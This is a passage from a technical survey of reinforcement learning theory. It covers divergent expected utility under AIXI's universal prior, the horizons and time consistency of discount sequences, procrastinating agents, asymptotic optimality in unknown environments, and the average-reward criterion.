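*On the expected total reward with unbounded returns for Markov decision processes* (Dufour and Genadot, 2017) proves that optimal policies exist when rewards can be unbounded in both directions and action sets need not be compact. *Unbounded Dynamic Programming via the Q-Transform* (Ma, Stachurski and Toda, 2022) converts unbounded problems into bounded ones using a transformation from Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. But all of these results place conditions on the environment, and AIXI's mixture contains every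 environment that a program can describe.

### Expectations that are infinite or undefined

If rewards can grow without restriction, their expected value may not exist. Suppose a fair coin is tossed until it lands tails, and the reward is 2^n if that happens on toss n. The expected reward is infinite, since each n contributes 2^n × 2^(−n) = 1. If the reward is instead −2^n for odd n, the contributions alternate between −1 and 1, and the expected reward does not exist.

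Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe several puzzles that follow. In one of them, a gambler can accept or decline each of infinitely many bets on when a fair coin first lands tails:

| Bet | Tails on toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | | | | 1.50 |
| 2 | −4 | +9 | | | 0.25 |
| 3 | | −10 | +21 | | 0.125 |
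| 4 | | | −22 | +45 | 0.0625 |

Every bet is favourable, but a gambler who takes them all loses exactly 1 whatever happens, because each win comes with a loss on the next bet that is larger by 1. Accepting the first n bets has an expected gain of 2 − 2^(−n), so each additional bet raises the expected gain. This gain approaches 2 as n grows, but accepting every bet gives −1. Continuity fails in the same way in the waiting problem, and Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that there is no best set of bets. For some sets, such as the odd-numbered bets, the expected gain is undefined.

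Another puzzle involves two lottery tickets, A and B, each with infinite expected value. Whatever either ticket turns out to be worth, the other is worth more on average. An agent that reasons case by case therefore pays a cent to swap A for B and another cent to swap back.

### Unbounded utility under a universal prior

These gambles are artificial, but Peter de Blanc (2007) showed in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that an agent with a universal prior faces one in every decision. His agent chooses an input to an unknown function on the natural numbers, and its utility depends on the output. If the absolute value of its utility is at least that of some unbounded computable function, the expected utility of every untested input does not converge. A computable utility function therefore has convergent expectations if and only if it is bounded.

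de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that interact with an environment. The theorem has two conditions:

- **Prior.** Every computable deterministic environment has positive probability. There is also a computable function ρ such that, for every program i that computes such an environment, ρ(i) is positive and no greater than that environment's probability.
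- **Utility.** The utility U assigns a real number to every infinite sequence of percepts. Among the sequences that continue what the agent has seen so far, U is "computably unbounded from above". This means that some program takes finite strings of percepts and, whenever it halts, returns an integer that is no greater than the utility of any continuation, and that these integers have no upper limit.

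Under these conditions, the expected utility of every policy is either +∞ or undefined. If U is also computably unbounded from below, every policy's expected utility is undefined. AIXI's prior meets the first condition because the length of any program for ν gives a computable lower bound on the weight 2^(−K(ν)), although no program computes these weights.

The proof uses the fact that short programs can produce enormous numbers. A 200-bit description has a weight of about 10^(−60), but the number it describes could be 10^(10^100).

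1. Let b(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs prints before halting. No computable function stays above b forever. If one did, we could write a program that looks up its own position in the list, computes the function there and prints something larger, which is a contradiction.
2. Each program k that prints a number N can be turned into an environment. The environment runs k, searches for a string of percepts that guarantees a utility of at least N, and produces that string whatever the agent does. This construction is computable, so the environment has probability at least 1/f(k) for some computable, nondecreasing function f.
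3. By step 1, b(j) exceeds f(j) for infinitely many j. For each such j, take the program among the first j that prints b(j). Its environment has utility at least b(j) and probability at least 1/f(j), so it adds at least 1 to the expected utility.
4. A sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 cannot converge to a finite number.

More experience does not help, because the environments in step 2 begin by reproducing everything the agent has seen, so Bayes' rule never lowers their probability. Choosing a different policy does not help either, because these environments ignore the agent's actions.

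This theorem does not apply to the rule for growing rewards, because that rule bounds the total. With B_t = 2^t and γ = 0.4, single rewards have no upper limit, but the weighted total never exceeds 4. At γ = 0.5, an environment that gives a reward of 2^t for N steps and nothing afterwards has a weighted total of N, and a short program can specify an enormous N. If rewards are never negative, every policy then has infinite value under AIXI's mixture. So when environments may give rewards up to a computable B_t, and the weights are computable, a finite sum of γ_t·B_t is both necessary and sufficient for AIXI.

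de Blanc lists four ways out. The utility could depend on something other than percepts, which puts it outside the theorem without guaranteeing convergence. The prior could leave out some computable environments. The utility could be bounded, which he considers perhaps the simplest approach. Or it could be uncomputable, and here his example is the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence, which is unbounded but, he writes, has a finite expectation.

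That example works for the sample prior in his paper, which gives program number i a weight of about 2^(−i), but it fails for AIXI's weights. For each n ≥ 2, there is an environment that shows n ones followed by zeros. If n is drawn with probability proportional to 1/(n·log²n), its entropy, the least average number of bits needed to describe it, is infinite. AIXI's weights on these environments are at least as large as these probabilities, up to a constant factor, so the expected complexity is infinite too.

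### What a bound costs

A bound also rules out some extreme gambles. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* reports an argument by the economist Robert Aumann that if utilities are unbounded, for any chance of winning, however tiny, some prize is good enough that the agent would give up a long and happy life for the gamble.

Arntzenius and colleagues reply that some reasonable preferences require unbounded utility. Their Methuselah would trade a guaranteed dollar for any positive chance p of living longer, provided the extra years are numerous enough. If his degrees of belief match the objective chances, the utility of those years must be more than 1/p times that of the dollar. Since p can be as small as we like, no bound on his utility is high enough. If a designer capped it at 1,000 times the utility of a dollar, Methuselah would refuse to pay a dollar for a one-in-2,000 chance of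 any number of extra years, contrary to his actual preferences.

The way a designer imposes the bound also affects what the agent prefers. Dividing by a constant preserves every comparison, but it only works if the rewards are already bounded. Squeezing unbounded rewards into a fixed range changes their relative sizes. If we replace r with r/(1 + r), a certain reward of 9 becomes 0.9, and a one-half chance of 99 becomes worth 0.495. The agent now prefers the certain reward, although the gamble was originally worth more than five times as much.

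Arntzenius and colleagues attribute the puzzles to the way agents combine infinitely many decisions. They hold that an agent should choose among complete patterns of decisions, and that it is not irrational if it loses money only because it cannot commit its future self to a plan. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence, arguing that it has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory.

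Even if the defence succeeds, it does not help AIXI. An agent that commits to one policy for all time still has to compare policies, and de Blanc's theorem shows that every policy has infinite or undefined expected utility if the agent has a universal prior and a computable, unbounded utility function over percepts. Arntzenius and colleagues can accept that a few strange sets of bets have no ranking because many other sets can be ranked, but here expected utility cannot rank any policies. A designer who shares Methuselah's preferences therefore has to compromise on them or exclude some computable environments from the agent's beliefs.

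## Choosing a discount sequence

With bounded rewards and finitely many actions, every summable discount sequence gives the agent an optimal policy, so the choice between sequences has to depend on other properties. Sequences differ in how far ahead the agent looks and in how that distance changes as the agent ages. Some ways of discounting also make the agent abandon its plans, and the choice of sequence limits what an agent can achieve if it doesn't initially know its environment.

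### How far ahead the agent looks

The ε-effective horizon at step k is the smallest number of steps h for which Γ_{k+h}/Γ_k ≤ ε. Rewards from step k+h onward carry at most a fraction ε of the weight remaining at step k. With ε = 1/2, this is the half-weight horizon. In the table, which draws on Hutter, Leike, and Lattimore and Hutter, k is the agent's age in steps.

| Discounting | Weight at age k on the reward at step t | Tail at age k | Half-weight horizon at age k | Finite sum | Consistent over time |
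|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime m | 1 if t ≤ m, otherwise 0 | m − k + 1 | (m − k + 1)/2 | yes | yes |
| Geometric, γ < 1 | γ^t | γ^k/(1 − γ) | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | yes | yes |
| Subgeometric | e^(−√t)/√t | ≈ 2e^(−√k) | ≈ 1.4√k | yes | yes |
| Quadratic | 1/(t(t+1)) | 1/k | k | yes | yes |
| Power, β > 1 | t^(−β) | ≈ k^(1−β)/(β − 1) | ≈ (2^(1/(β−1)) − 1)·k | yes | yes |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(t ln² t) | ≈ 1/ln k | ≈ k² | yes | yes |
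| Constant horizon H | 1 if t < k + H, otherwise 0 | H | H/2 | yes | no |
| Hyperbolic, κ > 0 | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | infinite | none | no | no |

(Horizons round up to whole steps. The subgeometric one is twice what Leike's formula gives, because that formula drops a factor of 2.)

For geometric discounting with γ = 0.95, about half of the remaining weight falls on the next 14 steps (ln 2/ln(1/0.95) ≈ 13.5) and 99% on the next 90, whether the agent is at step 1 or step 1,000,000. Hutter says such an agent plans at most about 10 to 20 steps ahead. For any horizon, some task needs a longer one. He notes that five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

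With quadratic weights, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Since 1/(t(t+1)) = 1/t − 1/(t+1), the terms cancel in the sum and the remaining weight at age k is exactly 1/k. It halves when the age doubles, so the half-weight horizon is 10 steps at age 10 and 1,000 steps at age 1,000. Hutter finds this appealing because the designer doesn't have to pick a time scale in advance, and he compares it to people, who at the age of k years seldom plan more than about k years ahead. But the tail is heavy, so an agent of age k has to look 99k steps ahead to cover 99% of the remaining weight. For power discounts, the half-weight horizon also depends strongly on the exponent β. It is three times the agent's age for β = 1.5 and about a thousand times its age for β = 1.1.

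Near-harmonic weights only just have a finite sum, and without the logarithm the sum would be infinite. At age 100, the half-weight horizon is already around 10,000 steps.

With a fixed lifetime of m steps, the horizon shrinks over time. If m is 1,000, the horizon is 500 steps at the start and 50 at step 901. The designer has to know the lifetime beforehand, and questions about the agent's long-run behaviour become meaningless. Geometric discounting can be read as a lifetime of unknown length, in which the agent survives each step with probability γ. Lattimore and Hutter mention this as a justification for geometric discounting, along with fixed interest rates.

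### When plans stay consistent

The last two rows of the table use weights that move along with the agent. In general, let d^k_t be the weight that the agent, at step k, puts on the reward at step t. These weights are time consistent if, in every environment, the agent's weights at different ages pick out the same optimal policies for the steps still to come. Lattimore and Hutter proved that this holds exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number α_k with

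d^k_t = α_k · d^1_t for all t ≥ k

The later weights must be a rescaling of the original ones. One direction of the proof is immediate, because rescaling the weights doesn't change the ranking of policies.

For the other direction, suppose that the later weights are not a rescaling. Then there are two future steps whose relative weight changes as the agent ages. For example, the agent might give the later of the two half the weight of the earlier one at step 1, but 0.8 times the weight at step k. Suppose it must choose, at step k or afterwards, between a reward of 0.65 at the earlier step and a reward of 1 at the later step. At step 1 it plans to take the 0.65, because the later reward is worth only 0.5. At step k it prefers the later reward, which is now worth 0.8. There is always a number between the two ratios, so there is always an environment in which the agent changes its mind.

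Any single sequence γ_1, γ_2, … that the agent uses at every age is therefore consistent, with α_k = 1. This includes the quadratic and near-harmonic weights. The agent's horizon keeps growing under these weights because time passes, not because its preferences change. With quadratic weights, a ten-step delay reduces the weight by a smaller fraction the later it starts. Delaying from step 1 to step 11 leaves only 1.5% of the weight, while delaying from step 10 to step 20 leaves 110/420, or 26%. These percentages are the same at every age.

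Economists more often assume sliding weights, which depend only on the delay, so that d^k_t = d^1_{t−k+1}. Robert Strotz proved in 1955, in continuous time, that the only consistent sliding weights are geometric. The discrete version follows from the theorem. Sliding weights satisfy d^2_{t+1} = d^1_t, and consistency requires d^2_{t+1} = α_2·d^1_{t+1}, so each weight is 1/α_2 times the one before it and the sequence is geometric.

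People don't seem to discount geometrically. Lattimore and Hutter cite experiments in which many people prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but would rather have $20 now than $50 in three weeks. Hyperbolic discounting fits this pattern. With κ = 1 per week, $50 in three weeks is worth 50/4 = $12.50, less than $20 now. Three years (156 weeks) earlier, the $50 is worth 50/160 = 31 cents and the $20 is worth 20/157 = 13 cents. A geometric discounter compares 50γ³ with 20 in both cases, so it makes the same choice both times.

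### Always one more step

Inconsistency can leave an agent with no reward, as Lattimore and Hutter show with an example. At each step, the agent can move right and wait, or move up and collect a reward, which it can do only once. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The agent uses a constant horizon of H = 2, so it weighs the current and next rewards equally and ignores later ones.

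At the first step the agent can have 1/2 now or 2/3 by waiting one step, so it waits and plans to move up next. At the second step it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 by waiting, so it waits again. It waits forever and earns nothing, although at every step it plans to collect a reward at the next one. An optimal policy exists for each step's weights, unlike in the waiting problem without discounting, but the agent never carries one out.

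A geometric agent that waits t steps before moving up gets γ^t·(t+1)/(t+2). For γ = 0.9:

| Steps waited, t | Reward | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.5000 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.6000 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0.6075 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 0.5832 |

The best choice is t = 2, which has a value of 0.6075. After waiting two steps, the agent still prefers its original plan, because receiving 3/4 now is worth more than waiting one more step, which is worth 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72.

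An agent that looks only two steps ahead can still avoid the trouble if it discounts the second step by 0.9. It compares 0.5 with 0.6, then 0.667 with 0.675, then 0.75 with 0.72, and moves up at the right moment. Lattimore and Hutter give a general bound that shows when such shortcuts are safe. The agent's loss, measured with its weights at step 1, is at most the sum of the changes in its weights from each step to the next, plus a remainder ε for rewards too late to matter. If an agent cuts off a summable sequence after N steps, each change is one new weight at the far end of its search, and the changes add up to roughly the weight between steps N and 2N. For γ = 0.9 and N = 50, that is less than 1% of the total weight. Rounding errors in the weights are harmless for the same reason. For the agent with equal weights, each new weight is as large as the others, so the bound does not usefully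 limit the loss.

Programs for chess and similar games often search to a fixed depth with no discounting. Lattimore and Hutter observe that these programs seldom procrastinate in practice, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly better reward for waiting.

### If the agent knows it will change its mind

An agent with inconsistent weights can do better by anticipating its later choices. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a recovering alcoholic who knows that temptation comes in the evening and pours the alcohol away in the morning.

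The formal definition treats the agent as a series of players, one for each time step. The player at step k chooses only the action at step k and aims to maximise reward under the weights d^k. A policy is a subgame perfect equilibrium if, after every history, no player can gain by changing its action while the other players stick to the policy.

Suppose that at step 1 an agent weights the next three rewards by 2, 1 and 2, and at step 2 it weights the remaining two by 3 and 1. The agent can stop immediately for a reward of 4, or continue for a reward of 1 and choose again.

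| Course of action | Rewards | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| Continue, then take 3 | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue, then take 1 and wait for 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent continues, expecting 9. At step 2 it takes the 3 and ends up with 5 by its original weights. An agent that foresees this stops immediately and gets 8.

With a finite horizon, reasoning backwards from the last step in this way always produces an equilibrium. An infinite horizon has no last step, and some infinite games have no equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter proved that this game has one under the same conditions that guarantee optimal policies. They set all rewards after step n to zero, find an equilibrium of the shortened game, and let n grow. As in the existence proof, compactness gives a convergent subsequence of these equilibria. Its limit is an equilibrium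 of the full game because late rewards hardly matter to any player.

Some equilibrium policies are not optimal for any fixed set of weights. Suppose the tempting reward at step 2 in the same example is 1 instead of 3. The agent at step 2 now waits for the later 3, so at step 1 it is right to continue. An agent that faces each version with probability one half therefore chooses the rewards 4, 0, 0 over 1, 1, 3 in one version and does the opposite in the other, and no fixed weights can produce both choices.

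There can also be several equilibria of different value. For the agent that looks two steps ahead, a player should wait if the next player will move up, and should move up if the next player will wait. So there are exactly two equilibria. In one, the agent moves up at odd steps and gets 1/2 immediately, and in the other, it moves up at even steps and gets 2/3 at step 2. Both are better than earning nothing, and the player at step 1 can get the better one by waiting, but in general there is no accepted rule for choosing among equilibria. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to use consistent weights.

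Their proof relies on compactness and gives no method for finding an equilibrium. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023) gave one for a special case in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*. At each step, their agent discounts future rewards geometrically, but the factor g(t) it uses changes with its age. If the factor is 0.95 at step 0, the agent prefers a reward of 110 at step 4 to one of 100 at step 3, since 0.95 × 110 = 104.5. If the factor then drops to 0.75 at step 1, the agent prefers the 100, since 0.75 × 110 = 82.5.

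The construction requires a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and a discount factor g(t) that converges. The limit must not be a degenerate point, which is a factor at which two policies with different value functions are both optimal. The difference in value between any two policies is a ratio of polynomials in the discount factor, so unless the policies are equivalent, it is zero at only finitely many factors. There are therefore only finitely many degenerate points. From some step T onward, g(t) is close enough to its limit that it no longer crosses any of them, and the same policy is optimal for all players. The algorithm gives them that policy, then works backwards from step T − 1 to the start, finding each player's best action under its own factor.

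With a constant discount factor, an optimal policy takes polynomial time to compute. But Gan and colleagues proved that when the factor varies over time, it is EXPTIME-hard to decide whether some equilibrium starts with a given action, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time in all cases. This is true even if the factor only drops from γ to 0 at step T. The difficulty comes from large values of T, which take few digits to write down but many steps to work back from. If the players ignore small gains, so that an approximate equilibrium is enough, the limit of g(t) may be a degenerate point, and the running time then depends mainly on how fast g(t) converges.

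### A simulation of three kinds of discounting

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested the theory in AIXIjs, a browser-based simulator for general reinforcement learning. The agent was a version of AIMU that approximates expectimax by sampling possible futures. It knew its environment, which isolated the effect of discounting. At each step it could take a reward of 4 and return to the start, or move along a chain that gave no reward until the sixth move, which gave 1,000. Each run lasted 200 steps. The agent searched 10 steps ahead with 10,000 samples, except under power discounting, where it searched 7 steps ahead with 100,000 samples. An action counted as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier.

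| Discounting | Parameter | Behaviour | Total reward | Inconsistent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ from 0.1 to 0.4 | always takes 4 | 792 | 0 |
| Geometric | γ = 0.5 | switches erratically | not given | 0 |
| Geometric | γ from 0.6 to 1.0 | always goes for 1,000 | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | κ from 1.0 to 1.6 | always takes 4 | 792 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | κ = 1.8 | takes 4, always planning to go for 1,000 next | 792 | 200 |
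| Hyperbolic | κ from 2.0 to 3.0 | always goes for 1,000 | 33,000 | 0 |
| Power | β = 1.01 | takes 4 for about 100 steps, then shifts to 1,000 | 15,412 | 0 |

The hyperbolic agent with κ = 1.8 procrastinates, as the theory allows, and the agent with power discounting becomes more patient with age without reversing a plan. Lamont and colleagues conclude that the results match the theory.

The match is weaker than it looks because the simulated behaviour doesn't follow from the stated formulas. Under the hyperbolic formula, a larger κ should make the agent less patient, but in the simulation it made the agent more patient. Even at κ = 3, the distant 1,000 is worth 1000/16 = 62.5 at the start, while six rewards of 4 total only 24 without any discount. An exact planner would therefore go for the 1,000 immediately at every κ tested. The power discounter should also do so from the first step, when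 the 1,000 is worth about 164 and six rewards of 4 are worth about 10. Something in the search or the code must account for the difference, so the experiment illustrates how inconsistent and increasingly patient agents behave, but it's poor evidence about which parameters produce them.

Procrastination does follow from the formula if the large reward is 120 instead of 1,000. With κ = 1 and a ten-step search, going for the large reward immediately is worth 21.9, taking one reward of 4 first is worth 22.5, and taking two first is worth 21.8. The best plan is therefore always to take one more small reward and then go for the large one. But after each small reward the agent is back at the start and makes the same plan again, so it never goes for the large reward.

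### Learning an unknown environment

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to explore, and its discounting determines whether exploring is worthwhile. If an agent plays slot machines with unknown odds and discounts geometrically, the optimal policy under its beliefs can settle permanently on a worse machine, because the extra information would increase its rewards mostly after its effective horizon. With quadratic weights the horizon grows, and Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent then eventually does as well as possible on such problems, and in ergodic Markov decision processes more generally.

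The apparent advantage of growing horizons can reverse for larger classes of environments. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) consider all computable deterministic environments. An agent's shortfall is the gap between the optimal value and its own value at the history it has actually reached. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall tends to zero in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the average shortfall over the first n steps tends to zero as n grows, which permits serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare. Neither standard penalises an agent for falling into a trap, because even an optimal policy would do badly once there is no way out.

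Laurent Orseau had already shown that AIXI fails even the weak standard, because in some environments it stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any policy could succeed. They assumed a computable, summable discount sequence whose tail never reaches zero, and defined a policy as a deterministic rule. They proved that:

- no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal;
- no computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal;
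- with the quadratic weights 1/(t(t+1)), no policy at all is weakly asymptotically optimal.

The result on computable policies has the shortest proof. For any computable policy, we can write an environment that runs the policy and gives a reward of 0 for the action it chooses and 1 for any other action. The policy therefore receives 0 at every step, although a reward of 1 is always available.

The other two proofs use a hidden reward. Suppose that up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives less. A good policy must eventually stop choosing down for long stretches, since each stretch lowers its value. Let T be a step after the last long stretch. We can change the environment so that, from T on, a long enough run of downs leads to a reward of 1 forever. The policy never makes that run, so it never encounters the change and falls short of the optimum from then on.

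The weak standard allows the agent some long stretches of choosing down, but whether it allows enough of them depends on the agent's horizon. With quadratic weights, the hidden reward can require choosing down from step t to step 2t and still be worth pursuing, because half of the weight that remained at step t still remains at step 2t. Such a run takes up half of the agent's life so far. If the agent makes infinitely many of these runs, its average shortfall does not converge to zero, and if it makes only finitely many, it can miss the reward.

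With geometric weights, the effective horizon is fixed and no later reward justifies a run much longer than it, so exploration can be short. Lattimore and Hutter constructed a weakly optimal policy for this case. It acts optimally for the first environment on a fixed list that fits its history, and at each step k it starts, with probability 1/k, a burst of about log k random actions. The bursts eventually outlast any fixed horizon, but they take up a shrinking share of the agent's time, about 95 of the first million steps on average. The policy is still incomputable, because no algorithm can find the first environment that fits. Lattimore and Hutter expected the construction to extend to horizons that grow like log t, and the impossibility result to those that grow at least linearly. Subgeometric discounting, with a horizon that grows like √t, falls between the two.

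Their abstract's claim that no agent can meet the strong standard is too broad. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) pointed out that the proof covers only deterministic policies, and constructed a randomised agent, Inq, that meets the standard. Inq succeeds with probability 1 in every computable environment, including random ones, if the effective horizon is bounded. This means that for each ε, some fixed number of steps is enough at every age. Geometric discounting satisfies this condition, but subgeometric, power and near-harmonic discounting do not.

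Randomisation helps because value is an expectation over the agent's future choices. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores infinitely often, yet its expected loss from exploring shrinks to zero. A deterministic agent that is about to explore for a whole horizon has a low value at that moment, whatever it does afterwards. Inq considers expeditions of every length, and the more it expects to learn from one, the more likely it is to follow it. It decides again at each step whether to continue, so it never commits to a long expedition. Because its prior has finite entropy, it has only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of exploring tends to zero.

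If we ask only for the expected shortfall to tend to zero, any summable discount sequence will do, including the quadratic one. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves this for an agent that draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for it over one effective horizon, then draws again. Cohen and colleagues describe this agent as weakly asymptotically optimal, but a vanishing expected shortfall does not imply that. Suppose an agent performs badly from step 2^n to step 2^(n+1) with probability 1/n, independently for each n. Its expected shortfall tends to zero, but with probability 1 it has infinitely many bad periods, each as long as all the time before it, so its average shortfall does not tend to zero.

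Exploring enough to meet the strong standard is also dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) assume that the true environment never lets the agent's value approach 1, the maximum. They prove that, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause it or permanently lose any recurring, recognisable chance to do so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent eventually either is destroyed or becomes so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried. They propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, and prove that in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality because the mentor may be mediocre.

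## Using average reward as the criterion

Every discount sequence favours some steps over others, and the designer has to decide which. Average reward avoids that decision. After m steps, the agent's running average is

U_m = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_m) / m

and the criterion is the limit of U_m as m grows, with expected rewards if the environment is random. All steps count equally and there is no effective horizon, so no task takes too long to be worth doing. Exploration costs nothing either, as long as it does no permanent damage, because a poor start does not change the limit. The criterion goes back to Ronald Howard's work on dynamic programming in 1960, and *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) credits the mathematician David Blackwell with its theoretical framework two years later.

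It has two faults. The limit may not exist, and when it does, it ignores any finite stretch of loss.

### An average that never settles

Hutter gives an example in which the reward is 1 for one step, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight, and so on.

| After step | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 127 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | 1 | 0.333 | 0.714 | 0.333 | 0.677 | 0.333 | 0.669 |

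Each new run is slightly longer than all the earlier runs combined, so it changes the average substantially. The average is exactly 1/3 after every run of zeros and approaches 2/3 after the runs of ones.

Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang (2013) point out in *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits* that this can happen with only one state and two actions, worth 1 and 0, because the policy can produce the pattern itself. In that example we could dismiss the policy, since always taking the better action earns more. The choice is harder if the agent has to decide at the start between these runs and a constant reward of 0.5. The constant reward is better for a lifetime of 15 steps, the runs are better for 31, and the constant reward is better again for 63. The order keeps reversing as the lifetime grows, so the limit cannot be used to rank the two options.

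### Losses that leave no trace

An agent that earns nothing for a billion steps and 1 at every step after that has a long-run average of 1, the same as an agent that earns 1 from the start. The average is also 1 if the losses continue forever but are rare enough, as when an agent earns 0 at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 1 at all others. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, call the criterion "often too asymptotic".

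Suppose all rewards are 0 until the agent presses a button, and 1 afterwards. Pressing it at any step gives an average of 1, so waiting one more step never lowers the average, but waiting forever gives 0. As with undiscounted totals, the value drops suddenly at the policy that never acts, so the earlier existence proof does not apply. In the earlier waiting example, where the agent receives a single reward for acting, the average is 0 whatever it does, so every policy is optimal, including the one that never acts.

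### When the average and the discounted value agree

Hutter compared average reward with the future discounted value V_k as k grows, keeping the discount sequence fixed. V_k is the weighted reward from step k onward, divided by Γ_k. He made the comparison for single reward sequences and noted that the results extend to random environments.

Either limit can exist without the other. If the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., the average tends to 1/2. With geometric weights, V_k is 1/(1 + γ) when the next reward is 1 and γ/(1 + γ) when it is 0. For γ = 0.9, V_k alternates between 0.526 and 0.474 forever. The swings are larger if the runs of ones and zeros have lengths 1, 2, 3, .... The average still tends to 1/2, but the runs eventually become longer than the agent's fixed horizon, so V_k is close to 1 at the start of a run of ones and close to 0 at the start of a run of zeros.

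With the doubling runs and near-harmonic weights, by contrast, V_k tends to 1/2 although the running average never converges. This is because the horizon grows so fast that V_k averages over more and more runs.

The important factor is how fast the horizon grows relative to the agent's age k, which Hutter measures with the ratio kγ_k/Γ_k. Dividing the remaining weight Γ_k by the current step's weight γ_k gives the number of steps the remaining weight would last if every step used as much as the current one. The ratio is therefore the agent's age divided by a kind of horizon. Hutter's theorems assume that the weights are monotone (never increasing).

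| Discounting | kγ_k/Γ_k | Limit | If the average converges, does V_k? | If V_k converges, does the average? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | (1 − γ)k | ∞ | not always | yes |
| Subgeometric | ≈ √k/2 | ∞ | not always | yes |
| Quadratic | k/(k + 1) | 1 | yes | yes |
| Power, β > 1 | ≈ β − 1 | β − 1 | yes | yes |
| Near-harmonic | ≈ 1/ln k | 0 | yes | not always |

**From average to discounted.** If kγ_k/Γ_k stays below some bound c and the running average converges to α, then V_k also converges to α. The proof splits the weights into layers, each of which weights a stretch of steps equally. For example, the weights 3, 2, 1 are the sum of 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0. V_k is therefore a mixture of plain averages over stretches that start at step k. The running averages determine these averages, because the total reward from step k to step j is jU_j − (k − 1)U_{k−1}. The subtraction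 magnifies errors when a stretch is short compared with k, but the bound c limits how much weight short stretches can have. Once the running averages are within ε of α, V_k is within (1 + 2c)ε of α.

**From discounted to average.** If kγ_k/Γ_k stays above some positive number and V_k converges to α, then the running average converges to α. The proof adds up the discounted weightings that start at steps k, k + 1, …, m, scaled so that their sum gives equal weight to every step from k to m. The weights beyond m contribute a multiple of V_{m+1}, which is also close to α, so we can subtract it. The condition keeps that multiple bounded when m is at least 2k. The average over the second half of any long history is therefore close to α. Repeating the argument on the first half, then on the first half of that, and so on, extends this to the whole history.

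If both limits exist, they are equal for every monotone discount sequence, with no condition on the ratio. When the ratio stays above a positive number, this follows from the previous result. Otherwise the ratio is small at infinitely many steps, and the argument with slices shows that V_k is close to the average at those steps. Since V_k converges, its limit must equal the limit of the average. The result covers sequences that alternate between geometric and near-harmonic stretches, for which the ratio is neither bounded above nor bounded away from zero.

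The conditions on the ratio cannot be weakened. For any monotone weights with kγ_k/Γ_k unbounded, Hutter places runs of ones that each take up about half of the remaining weight but a share of the steps so far that tends to 0. The average then tends to 0, while V_k is at least 1/2 at the start of every run. If the ratio instead gets arbitrarily close to 0, he places runs from step k to step 2k at widely separated points where they carry almost none of the remaining weight. V_k then tends to 0, but the average rises to at least 1/2 by the end of each run and falls below 1/4 before the next.

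Power discounting is the boundary case because its horizon is proportional to the agent's age. The running average converges only if runs become short compared with the agent's age, and V_k only if they become short compared with the horizon. Under power discounting these requirements coincide, so the running average converges exactly when V_k does. Hutter recommends quadratic discounting partly because of this equivalence. With the doubling runs and quadratic weights, neither converges, and both keep swinging between 1/3 and 2/3.

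Monotone weights are essential. If the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and every odd step has weight zero, V_k is always 0 but the average is 1/2. Hutter also gives a smoother example, with weights (2 + cos(π√(2k)))/k² and alternating runs of ones and zeros of lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. The weights oscillate in step with the runs, so zeros always get more weight than ones. V_k tends to 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.34, while the average is 1/2. Hutter gives the limit of V_k as 1/2 − 1/π, but that is the result for 1 + cos, not 2 + cos.

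These theorems compare two values of the same reward sequence, so a policy that is optimal for discounted reward may not have the best average, even with power weights. Ross's *Non-Discounted Denumerable Markovian Decision Models* gives an example. With its costs turned into rewards, the agent earns 1/2 for every step it waits. It can leave after any number of steps n, and then it earns 1 for each of the next n steps and 0 forever after. Waiting forever averages 1/2, and every policy that leaves averages 0. But with the weights 1/t³, about three quarters of the remaining weight falls on the n steps with reward 1, so the optimal policy leaves.

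### Repairs

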